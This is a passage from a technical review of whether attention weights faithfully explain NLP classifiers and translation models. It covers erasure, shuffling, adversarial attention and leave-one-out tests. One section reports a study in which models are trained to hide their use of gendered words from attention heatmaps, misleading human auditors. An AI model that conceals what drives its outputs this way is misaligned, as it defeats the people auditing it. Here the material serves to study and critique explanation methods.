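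Serrano and Smith acknowledge part of this problem. Their criterion concerns only the predicted class, but a large weight might mark a position that pushes strongly towards another class. In "dull but moving film", "dull" matters a great deal, but it does not help explain why the classifier chose "positive". Whether a heatmap should highlight "dull" depends on what the reader wants to know.

### Decisions that flip late

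Whichever ranking they used, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large fraction of the positions to change the model's decision. This was most pronounced in the flat recurrent models, which attend to individual words. In several of their plots, the median fraction is at or close to 1. They conclude that in many cases the highly weighted positions were not the real reason for the decision. They also doubt that a set of hundreds of words, even a minimal one, could explain anything to a person.

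The first conclusion doesn't follow from late flips alone. If every vector in a text favours the predicted class, then the average of any remaining vectors also favours it, so no erasure can reverse the decision while any vector remains, whatever the ranking. The positions with the largest weights may still have contributed the most. A late flip does show that the evidence is spread across nearly all the vectors.

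Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders supports this explanation. In flat convolutional models, each vector can draw on only a few neighbours. Their decisions flipped much sooner than those of flat recurrent models, and the decisions of models without an encoder flipped sooner still. Recurrent encoders seem to copy information about the class from a few informative words into many vectors. The difference was smaller in the hierarchical models, perhaps because a sentence's close neighbours make up much of a short text.

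### Deleting words in order of attention

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) repeated the test by deleting words from the input. They used five of Jain and Wallace's datasets, two forms of attention and five encoders, including BERT, a pretrained transformer. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder processes each word separately. The table gives the average percentage of words they had to delete before the decision flipped.

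| | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| LSTM | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| GRU | 57 | 46 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| MLP | 41 | 21 | 17 |

The order of the rankings matches Serrano and Smith's results for models with encoders. The MLP result is surprising because attention did well in their models without an encoder but does badly here. Deleting words instead of erasing their attention weights can't explain the difference, since the two are equivalent in an encoder that doesn't mix words. The number of classes may explain it. These tasks are binary, so the gradient measures support for the predicted class against the one other class, whereas with five or ten classes it combines several other classes.

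Chrysostomou and Aletras also ranked words by their leave-one-out scores. On IMDB, averaged over all encoders and both forms of attention, the model's decision flipped after deleting 38% of the words in order of attention, 22% in order of leave-one-out, and about 15% in order of integrated gradients. Attention was the worst of the three guides to which words matter together, and integrated gradients was better than leave-one-out.

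The proposed remedy multiplies each hidden state by both its attention weight and a trained score for the word that doesn't depend on context. In the GRU, the simplest version cut the deletions needed by the product ranking from 43% to 16%. But attention alone became worse at finding the most important word. Deleting the word with the highest attention weight flipped 7.3% of decisions with additive attention, down from 8.4%, and 4.3% with scaled dot-product attention, down from 5.4%. This makes sense because a state's influence now depends on the weight times the new score, and an attention heatmap shows only the weight.

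### Erasing attention in machine translation

A translation model computes new attention weights for every word it produces, so researchers can apply the erasure test at each step. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with a German-to-English LSTM model. They erased the highest weight at one step and checked whether the model would still produce the same word, without affecting the rest of the translation.

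Erasing the top attention weight changed 48% of the function words, such as "the" and "is", that the translation model produced, and 85% of the content words. In Serrano and Smith's hierarchical recurrent models, it changed about one classification in ten. The figures are not directly comparable, because the translation model chooses from 50,000 words, and Serrano and Smith had warned that almost anything might flip a decision with so many options.

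The reverse experiment strengthens the result for content words. When Moradi and colleagues gave the model only the source position with the highest weight, it still produced 83% of content words and 71% of function words. Since 85% of content words changed without that position, at least 68% both changed without it and stayed the same with it alone. For these words, the heatmap highlights a source position that the model needed.

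Function words depend more on the words the model has already produced. These influence the output through the decoder's own state, which bypasses attention, so an attention heatmap can't show their effect. But the decoder's state is not enough by itself. With every attention weight set to zero, the model kept only 9% of function words, all of them commas, and no content words.

Moradi and colleagues also tried equal weights and randomly shuffled ones. At least one of the three changes left the output the same for 68% of function words and 21% of content words. They conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's choices. The end-of-sentence marker stayed the same in 94% of cases, so attention is a poor tool for finding out why a translation stops too early.

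Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same three changes to define a faithfulness score, the share of output words that change under all three. For Czech to English, an ordinary model scored 78% on content words and 33% on function words. Further training with an extra term that rewards the model for giving its original word a low probability when the attention weights are altered raised these scores to 89% and 82%. Translation quality did not fall, and in a separate comparison it improved slightly, from 19.7 to 20.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

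Making attention sparser did not have this effect. With a penalty that roughly halved the spread of the weights, the share of content words that changed after erasure fell from 83% to 78% in the Czech model and stayed at 81% in the German one.

The extra training does improve the score, but the gain is easy to overinterpret because the training rewards almost exactly what the score measures. Some of the gain transferred between tests, as training only with shuffled weights raised the share of Czech function words that changed after erasure from 46% to 74%. But a model whose output changes whenever its attention changes gets a perfect score, even if its largest weights fall on source words that contribute little to the translation.

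## Replacing the attention distribution with a different one

Besides correlating attention weights with another score for the same words, researchers can keep the encoder's vectors, substitute a different set of weights, and see whether the output changes. Erasing one weight is a mild version of this, because the other weights keep their relative sizes. Jain and Wallace replaced the whole distribution. They reasoned that if a heatmap explains a prediction, a very different heatmap should lead to a different prediction. If it doesn't, they consider the second heatmap as plausible an explanation as the first.

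### Shuffling the weights

In their first procedure, they randomly shuffle a text's attention weights across its positions, run the output layer with the shuffled weights, and record the total variation distance (TVD) from the original output. They repeat this 100 times and take the median. The weights in "a dull film" (0.2, 0.5 and 0.3) have only six possible orders, which give probabilities between 0.711 and 0.858 and a median TVD of 0.082.

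Jain and Wallace plotted the median change in output against the largest attention weight in each text. In many texts, the output changed little even though one word had a large weight. For the film review in which "waste" has a large weight, the model's predicted probability of a positive review is 0.01, and the median change was 0.006.

Such changes are small when the pushes v_t in the logit formula are similar, because any set of weights then gives nearly the same logit. The pushes are similar if a BiLSTM has spread the evidence over the whole text. Averaged over all shuffles, every position gets a weight of 1/T, so the average logit is the unweighted average of the pushes. TVD also understates changes to confident predictions. For example, a rise in the probability of a positive review from 0.010 to 0.016 is small in TVD but increases the odds by about 60%.

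The diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspect that the prediction drops when the few words that reliably indicate the disease lose their weight. A record without diabetes contains no such words, so shuffling changes the output much less.

### Searching for the most different weights

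The second procedure looks for weights that differ as much as possible from the original α while leaving the output almost unchanged. For a set of k alternatives, Jain and Wallace maximise

Σ_i JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σ_(i<j) JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i.

The first sum grows with the alternatives' distance from the original weights, and the second with their differences from one another. The limit ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. In practice, the optimisation is gradient-based, with a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit. The reported value is the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights among the alternatives that stay within the limit.

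This JSD was often close to its maximum of 0.69. In the "waste" review, the search moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Attention was somewhat harder to manipulate in texts with one dominant weight, but the trend was weak. Diabetes was again the exception, with low JSDs for positive cases and high ones for negative cases.

For a binary classifier, the most distant alternative puts all its weight on one or two positions. JSD is a convex function of the alternative weights, so its maximum lies at a corner of the permitted region, and every corner has this form. If a position has 1% of the original attention and a push close to the logit, giving it all the weight produces a JSD of 0.665 and leaves the output nearly unchanged. A BiLSTM that copies class information into many vectors will probably produce such a position in a 179-word review. "A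 dull film" has no such position, and the largest JSD that leaves its output exactly unchanged is 0.12.

The limit on TVD also constrains the logit much less when the prediction is confident. If the original probability is 0.5, a change of up to 0.01 can move the logit by at most 0.04 in either direction. If the original probability is 0.01, the same change can move the logit from −4.6 to any value below −3.9, however negative.

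Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights their search finds. They also note that the search may find a second valid explanation, if the original attention highlights enough evidence for the prediction but not all of it. One of their question-answering examples reads, "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." Asked where Sandra is, the model attends to the second "garden". Moving the attention to the first changes the output by only 0.003, which is unsurprising because both positions contain the right answer.

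### Two objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The model computes them from the encoder's vectors, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that any one model could produce all of them.

The second objection is that finding another explanation does not show the original one is wrong. A long review almost certainly has other attention weights that give a binary classifier the same output, since even the three-word input "a dull film" does. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that the experiments lack a baseline for how much attention normally varies between trained models.

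The first objection seriously weakens the claim that the alternative heatmaps are equally plausible explanations, because the model would never produce them. It does not affect the finding that the output is insensitive to the weights. How strong the second objection is depends on how people read heatmaps. If someone concludes that the model classified a review as negative because of "waste", and would otherwise have classified it as positive, the alternative heatmaps can disprove that claim.

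### Equal weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on binary classification with an LSTM. They first trained models that give every position the same attention weight. This barely lowered the F1 score on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, so they dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain anything in a task that doesn't need it. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as a borderline case.

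Training a model with equal attention weights is a sensible way to choose datasets, but it tests whether a model could learn the task without attention, not whether a trained model relies on its weights. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights was only 0.8 percentage points less accurate than one with learned attention. When they trained a model normally and imposed equal weights only at test time, accuracy fell by 6.3 points. On Yelp, the losses were 0.5 and 6.3 points. The trained models therefore depended on their weights much more than the tasks required.

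For the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST. For patients without diabetes, they varied widely without any attempt to make them differ, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients are less impressive.

### Attention weights as guides for a simpler model

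The third test transfers the LSTM's attention weights to a model that reads each word separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept each text's weights fixed in training and testing, and trained only the rest of the simpler model. If the weights improve its predictions, they must contain some information about which words are useful. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
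| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level model, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

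The simpler model performs better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learns itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also outperforms an LSTM with equal weights on all four datasets, though by only 0.002 on SST. The last row uses weights from a model trained to produce a different attention distribution (see the fourth test). These weights work poorly on every dataset except the anemia records, where they were also closer to the original weights.

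The LSTM's weights are therefore not arbitrary, but part of their benefit may come from the LSTM having read the whole text first. If the LSTM gives more weight to words that support its answer, the weights pass on some of that answer to a model that could not have produced it alone.

The test also does not measure whether the weights are faithful to the model that produced them. An adversarial LSTM does use its strange weights to compute its output. These weights fail as guides because the vectors they select contain information from elsewhere in the text, while the words at those positions are not very informative.

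### Training a model to attend differently

The fourth test answers the objection that nobody had shown one model producing all the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to imitate the original's outputs while attending to different positions. For each text, its loss is

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b),

where b is the original model and a the adversary. A larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. With λ = 0 the new model only imitates the outputs, which shows how much attention differs without any pressure. The results below are averages over the test texts.

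| | F1 | TVD from original output | JSD from original attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, λ = 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDB, λ = 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDB, λ = 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| IMDB, λ = 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |
| Diabetes, λ = 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes, λ = 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Diabetes, λ = 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |

Moving a share s of the attention onto positions that previously had none gives a JSD of s · ln 2, so a JSD of 0.405 is equivalent to moving 58% of the attention. On IMDB, a change of this size hardly affected the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter highlight the model with this JSD because it has the best F1 score among those with a JSD above 0.4, but the next one differs much more in its attention and is almost as accurate. On SST, attention could change with almost no loss in performance, and equal weights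 did even better than the trained adversary. The diabetes model was harder to imitate with very different attention, especially for positive cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter call the effect in the earlier experiments "a considerable exaggeration", because searching for a new distribution separately for each text gives a larger JSD for the same change in output. They concede that most of their own results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They confirm that adversarial weights exist for LSTMs in some classification tasks, and say this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful account of a prediction. AIhub's summary of their work, *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), also cautions against a one-size-fits-all view of attention.

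Their results are closer to Jain and Wallace's position than the title of their paper suggests. Still, the adversary is a different model with a different encoder, so while it proves that nobody can infer a model's attention from its predictions, it does not prove that the original model's heatmap misrepresents that model.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, looked at a more practical danger, that someone might train a model to conceal its use of particular words. They argue that the weights Jain and Wallace found pose no such danger, because the model never produces them. Their own method adds a penalty to the training loss,

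−λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total attention on a chosen set of words. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made the models more likely to use gender. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "he" and "Ms." and was 96.4% accurate. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% and accuracy stayed the same. A model trained on biographies without the gendered words was only 93.3% accurate, so the penalised model was presumably still using those words.

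A second task made this inference safer. The label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography, so a model that ignored the pronouns could not be perfect. A BiLSTM trained without them was 63.3% accurate. When the pronouns were included and the penalty was applied, the BiLSTM gave them practically no attention and was still 100% accurate.

The method did not always work. Pruthi and colleagues also added an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review itself. The BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%, but BERT's stayed at about 91% with almost no attention on the review.

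They then showed three graduate students heatmaps for 50 examples from each of three surgeon-or-physician models and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions.

| | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Rating of the heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
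| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Penalised attention | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate. The adversary's heatmaps usually highlighted a single uninformative word, which the students did not find credible. The penalised model kept its attention on relevant words such as "medicine" and removed it only from the gendered ones. The study is very small. Because nobody established which individual predictions depended on gender, the 66% does not measure accuracy. But the study shows how a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead people.

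Erasing attention weights showed how the models used pronouns while giving them little attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly, because the encoder had already copied the information into other vectors. A model with no encoder fell to about 50%. It could not copy the information elsewhere, so it had made the pronouns' vectors much larger to offset their small weights. For example, if a word's attention weight α_t falls from 0.5 to 0.005, making its vector v_t 100 times as large leaves the contribution α_t v_t unchanged.

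These results show that an auditor cannot rely on an attention heatmap without knowing how the developer trained the model. The models were deliberately trained to produce misleading attention weights, so the results don't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Vashishth and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly reflect the choice of task. They tested classifiers that read one text, models that relate two texts, and translation models. The table shows their results with additive attention, measured by BLEU for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

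| | Learned weights | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Shuffling the attention weights gave a similar contrast. In hand-checked samples, accuracy fell from 91% to 84% on IMDB, but from 98% to 24% on bAbI.

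Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attention in single-text classifiers to a gate, a component that scales each vector by an amount that depends on the input. The weights depend only on the vectors they scale when there is one text, but also on the other text when there are two. They conclude that the weights in single-text tasks do not reflect the model's reasoning. This doesn't follow, because a gate still controls how much each vector contributes, and their own IMDB model lost 6.3 points when they overrode it.

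The large losses with two texts also have a simpler explanation. In their inference models, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's vectors, and the hypothesis affects that average only through the attention weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the hypothesis, and 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The experiment shows that the model needs the attention layer to connect the texts, but not that the words with the largest weights were the most important.

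Other results also suggest that attention can be essential to a task and still be a poor explanation. Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated with leave-one-out scores no better in question answering than in classification. In English-to-German translation, Pruthi and colleagues reduced the attention on the source words that matched each translated word from 20.6% to 7.0%, and BLEU fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. In their simpler sequence tasks, some models attended one or two positions away from the right word.

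Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling attention in BERT and a Transformer translation model lowered performance on all three kinds of task. These networks use attention to build their vectors, so shuffling it also damages the encoder. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes from such conflicting evaluations that attention is not guaranteed to work as an explanation for every task.

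### Whether researchers can change attention in isolation

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, question whether any of these replacements can support a causal conclusion. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causal explanation requires "surgical" interventions. If A affects C both directly and through B, isolating the direct effect requires changing A while holding B fixed. They argue that attention experiments fail this condition because attention is the last stage of a larger system, and the other relevant variables lie in earlier layers. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does.

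This goes too far for the classifiers in these experiments. The text determines the encoder's vectors, which affect the output both directly and through the attention weights. A researcher who overwrites the weights but keeps the vectors fixed holds the other cause constant, as the definition seems to require. The result is a well-defined causal effect of the weights on the output.

The argument is stronger against heatmaps of words, because a word affects the output through its own vector, its neighbours' vectors and all the weights. Changing one weight does not isolate any of these routes. Grimsley and colleagues also point out that an alternative heatmap may look implausible and still describe a real causal relationship.

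### What an unchanged output proves

In the earlier example "dull boring film", the weights were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the pushes were 3, 3 and 0. Moving all the weight on "dull" to "boring" leaves the logit at 2.4 and the probability of a negative review at 0.917. With the original weights, the vector for "dull" supplied 1.2 of the 2.4, so the unchanged output doesn't show that the word played no part.

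The unchanged output shows that the original weights were not necessary for the prediction, given the encoder's vectors. Whether they contributed to it depends on the products α_t v_t in the original run, which an alternative distribution cannot change. Jain and Wallace write that one cannot conclude that a model made a prediction *because* it attended to its inputs in a specific way. This is correct if "because" means that the prediction would otherwise have been different, but their experiments do not rule out that the weights contributed.

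If replacing the attention weights changes the output, the weights clearly matter, but the change doesn't show that the word with the largest weight is the most important. An auditor also couldn't replace the weights in Pruthi and colleagues' BiLSTM to find out whether it uses gender, because the encoder has already copied that information into the vectors for other words. The auditor would have to change the gendered words in the text.

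## Tests of whether erasure is a sound reference

Leave-one-out scores can miss evidence that the text contains twice, and deleting words may produce a text unlike anything in the training data. Other importance measures often disagree with one another, which makes them harder to use as a check on erasure. Researchers have proposed remedies for several of these problems, but most also change what the score measures.

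### Redundant evidence

Suppose an encoder reads each word of the review "dull boring film" separately. The attention weights are 0.5 on "dull", 0.5 on "boring" and practically zero on "film", and the words' pushes towards "negative" are 3, 3 and 0. The logit is 3, so the probability of a negative review is 0.953. Deleting either "dull" or "boring" shifts its weight to the other, so the logit stays at 3. Deleting "film" doesn't change it either. All three leave-one-out scores are zero, although the attention weights are correctly concentrated on the two words that carry the evidence.

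Erasing sets of words solves this problem. Deleting both adjectives leaves only "film" and lowers the probability to 0.5, so the pair has a score of 0.453. But the right set is hard to find in a long text. Hase and colleagues compared search methods with LIME and integrated gradients on BERT classifiers, usually allowing each method 1,000 passes through the network per text. Drawing random sets and keeping the best gave better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. The best method started from ten random sets and made small changes to each, keeping only those that improved the score. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, it found sets whose removal lowered the model's confidence by 73 percentage points on average, compared with 52 for LIME. Ranking words individually is therefore a poor way to find the words that matter together, whatever method produces the ranking.

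Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, keep one score per word but average over sets. For a text of n words, the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of the other words and f(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are present. The same number results from adding the words one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that word i makes. In the example, whichever adjective comes first raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.953, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.226. "Film" gets zero, and the scores add up to the full change of 0.453.

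This average loses information that leave-one-out preserves. If a model outputs 0.953 only when "not" and "bad" are both present, and 0.5 otherwise, the Shapley values of the two words are again 0.226 each, the same as for two words that can replace each other. The leave-one-out scores differ, at 0.453 each for "not" and "bad" and zero each for two interchangeable words. No single set of word scores can be added up to predict the effect of every erasure, because "dull" and "boring" would each need a score of zero, yet their scores would have to sum to 0.453. Part of the problem is therefore giving each word a single score, which attention heatmaps also do.

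Exact Shapley values require up to 2ⁿ runs of the model, so researchers approximate them. Shapley values also require the model's output on many fragments of the text, most of them far less natural than a sentence with one word missing.

Redundancy makes a low correlation with leave-one-out weaker evidence against attention, but it probably doesn't explain all of Jain and Wallace's results. Their averaging encoder processed the same texts, with the same repeated evidence, and its attention agreed much better with leave-one-out than the BiLSTM's did. Redundancy could still explain this difference, however, because a BiLSTM can add more of it by copying evidence into many vectors.

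### Confident predictions on fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input, stopping before the model's prediction changed, and examined the words that remained. They estimated importance from the gradient, and report that this estimate selects the same words as actual leave-one-out scores. They applied the procedure to recurrent models for answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), natural language inference (SNLI) and answering questions about images (VQA), shortening only the question or the hypothesis.

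When the procedure also searched over different orders of deletion, it left an average of 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", yet the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Under the ERASER definition, the sufficiency of "did" would be −0.13, which counts as excellent.

People could not do the same. The table gives the percentage of answers crowd workers got right (F1 scores for SQuAD). The last column shows the results after an extra round of training.

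| | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

These figures concern plausibility and do not show that erasure misdescribes the model. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a paragraph mentions where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Without "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model gives the same answer with about the same confidence. Leave-one-out therefore correctly rates "Broncos" as unimportant to this model. Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than to leave-one-out.

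The fragments also seem to reflect more than the quirks of a single network. When Feng and colleagues gave reduced SNLI texts to a second model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Both models had probably learned the same superficial patterns in the data.

Another result casts more doubt on leave-one-out, because it shows that the scores can change greatly when the text changes slightly. In the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", deleting one unimportant word made "advertisement" the most important word, and deleting another made it the least important, although the model's answer stayed the same throughout. Leave-one-out scores describe how the model responds to small changes in one exact text. Feng and colleagues show this with an example and do not measure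 how often it happens.

To address this, they trained the model further to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced texts while still answering the full ones. Accuracy on full texts changed by less than one percentage point, and the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. After this training, the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened texts instead did not produce this improvement.

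### The out-of-distribution objection

Bastings and Filippova give the usual form of the objection, which they take from Hooker and colleagues (2019). The model's confidence may fall after an erasure because the altered text is unlike the training data, not because an important word is missing.

Hase and colleagues share the concern, but for a different reason. For a given trained model, they say, replacing the word clearly caused the change in prediction. A model that had learned to handle such texts might have responded differently, but it would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas on texts unlike the training data, the output also depends on arbitrary factors, such as the network's random starting values. They call explanations "socially misaligned" if they convey something other than what people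 expect.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token creates an input that never occurred in that training. To add invented numbers, suppose two training runs both give "dreadful" a 95% probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 30% and the other 70%. The importance of "dreadful" is then 0.65 in the first model and 0.25 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

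This objection affects some of the attention experiments much more than others. A 179-word film review with one word missing is still very similar to an intact review. Removing one word from a 14-word sentence changes it more. Some tests delete words until the decision flips, and a text that has lost most of its words may be quite unlike the training data. When Serrano and Smith erased attention weights and rescaled the rest, the output layer still received a weighted average of vectors that the encoder had produced for a real text, though the model might never assign those weights itself.

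### Filling the gap with a language model

Averaging the classifier's output over a language model's suggestions for the missing word should make the altered texts look more like real ones.

Hase and colleagues tested this along with four other ways of removing words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, ten times each on SNLI and SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, on the assumption that it falls further when the altered text is less familiar to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked attention to the removed positions. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zeroed word vectors than with the mask token. With RoBERTa on SST-2, it was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging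 over a language model's suggestions regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method.

Accuracy may be the wrong test for the approach that Covert and colleagues consider the most principled, which did poorly here. If "dull" is missing from "a dull film", a language model may well suggest "great". "A great film" is natural text, and a classifier that calls it positive is right about that text but wrong according to the original label. A mask token adds no such misleading evidence. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both unfamiliar text and changed meaning, but Hase and colleagues wanted to measure only the effect of unfamiliar text.

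### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues avoid unfamiliar inputs by retraining. They take the features that a method ranks highest, remove them from both the training and test data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy drops. If the method found important features, accuracy should drop more than it does after removing random ones. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) reports that gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings on this test.

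The retrained model has seen incomplete inputs in training, so any loss in performance can no longer be explained by their unfamiliarity. However, the test no longer measures what the original model relied on. In Li and colleagues' experiment with word vectors, for example, dimension 31 would have seemed unimportant, because another dimension took its place after retraining. Redundant words cause the same problem. If "dull" and "boring" usually appear together, a model trained without "dull" can learn to use "boring" instead.

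Hase and colleagues add that the test can only evaluate a large set of explanations at once, so it cannot be used to check whether a single heatmap is right. They make a related criticism of a proposal by Jethani and colleagues, which leaves the original model unchanged and evaluates the explanations with a second model trained on incomplete inputs. The second model's scores may not reflect how the original model works.

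### Training the model on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues' own solution is to train the model they want to explain on incomplete texts from the start. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between methods of removing words almost disappeared.

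It also changed the scores that researchers use to judge explanations. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT in percentage points (higher is better).

| | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, new training | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | Integrated gradients, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
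| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

Most scores are lower with the new training, which suggests that part of the apparent success of explanations in ordinary models comes from how these models respond to unfamiliar inputs. LIME's lead over integrated gradients also shrinks on every dataset but never disappears. At least in this case, unfamiliar inputs distorted the size of the scores without changing which method scored better. Hase and colleagues did not evaluate attention weights, so their results don't show whether the same holds for comparisons between attention and erasure.

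Feng and colleagues also trained on shortened texts, but they taught the model to be uncertain when little text remains, not to predict the label from whatever remains, as Hase and colleagues did. The same word could have considerably different erasure scores in the two models. Training on incomplete texts makes them familiar inputs, but researchers still have to choose how the model should respond when a word is missing.

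The remedy also requires retraining the model, so an auditor who wants to know why a deployed classifier rejected an application would learn about the retrained classifier instead.

### Counting only erasures that training covered

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose making this remedy a requirement. They define an input token's importance as the change in the output's logit when a baseline representing absence replaces the token, which is a leave-one-out score. They consider the score meaningful only if it meets a condition they call *validity*. This requires the developer to have trained the model on such altered inputs or explicitly regularised it for them. Otherwise, they argue, the score reflects how the model extrapolates rather than the token's actual role.

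Their model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because it is trained on texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to restore the masked tokens. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with applying the same idea during fine-tuning, and they extend it to pretraining.

The proposal comes from Guide Labs, which built the model, and the condition suits a masked diffusion model particularly well. The condition would exclude most of the leave-one-out results in the debate about attention, because they come from deleting words from the input of ordinary BiLSTMs. That seems too strict for single deletions from long texts. The condition is more convincing for large erasures, where a model's response has little basis in its training.

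Validity also fails to solve the redundancy problem. Masking "dull" in "dull boring film" may be a familiar change and still give a score of zero. Madsen and colleagues' second condition, *agreement*, requires the scores to predict the effects of the erasures in question. If these include erasing both words, leave-one-out fails because it predicts no change in the logit, when in fact the logit changes by 3.

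### Scores that rise when more text remains

Some researchers try to make erased texts less strange by erasing tokens at random. In this "soft" version, a token with an importance score of 0.8 keeps its vector with probability 0.8 and otherwise has it replaced with zeros. If s_i is the score of token i, a text of m tokens keeps s_1 + … + s_m of them on average. A method that gives higher scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, even if it ranks the tokens badly.

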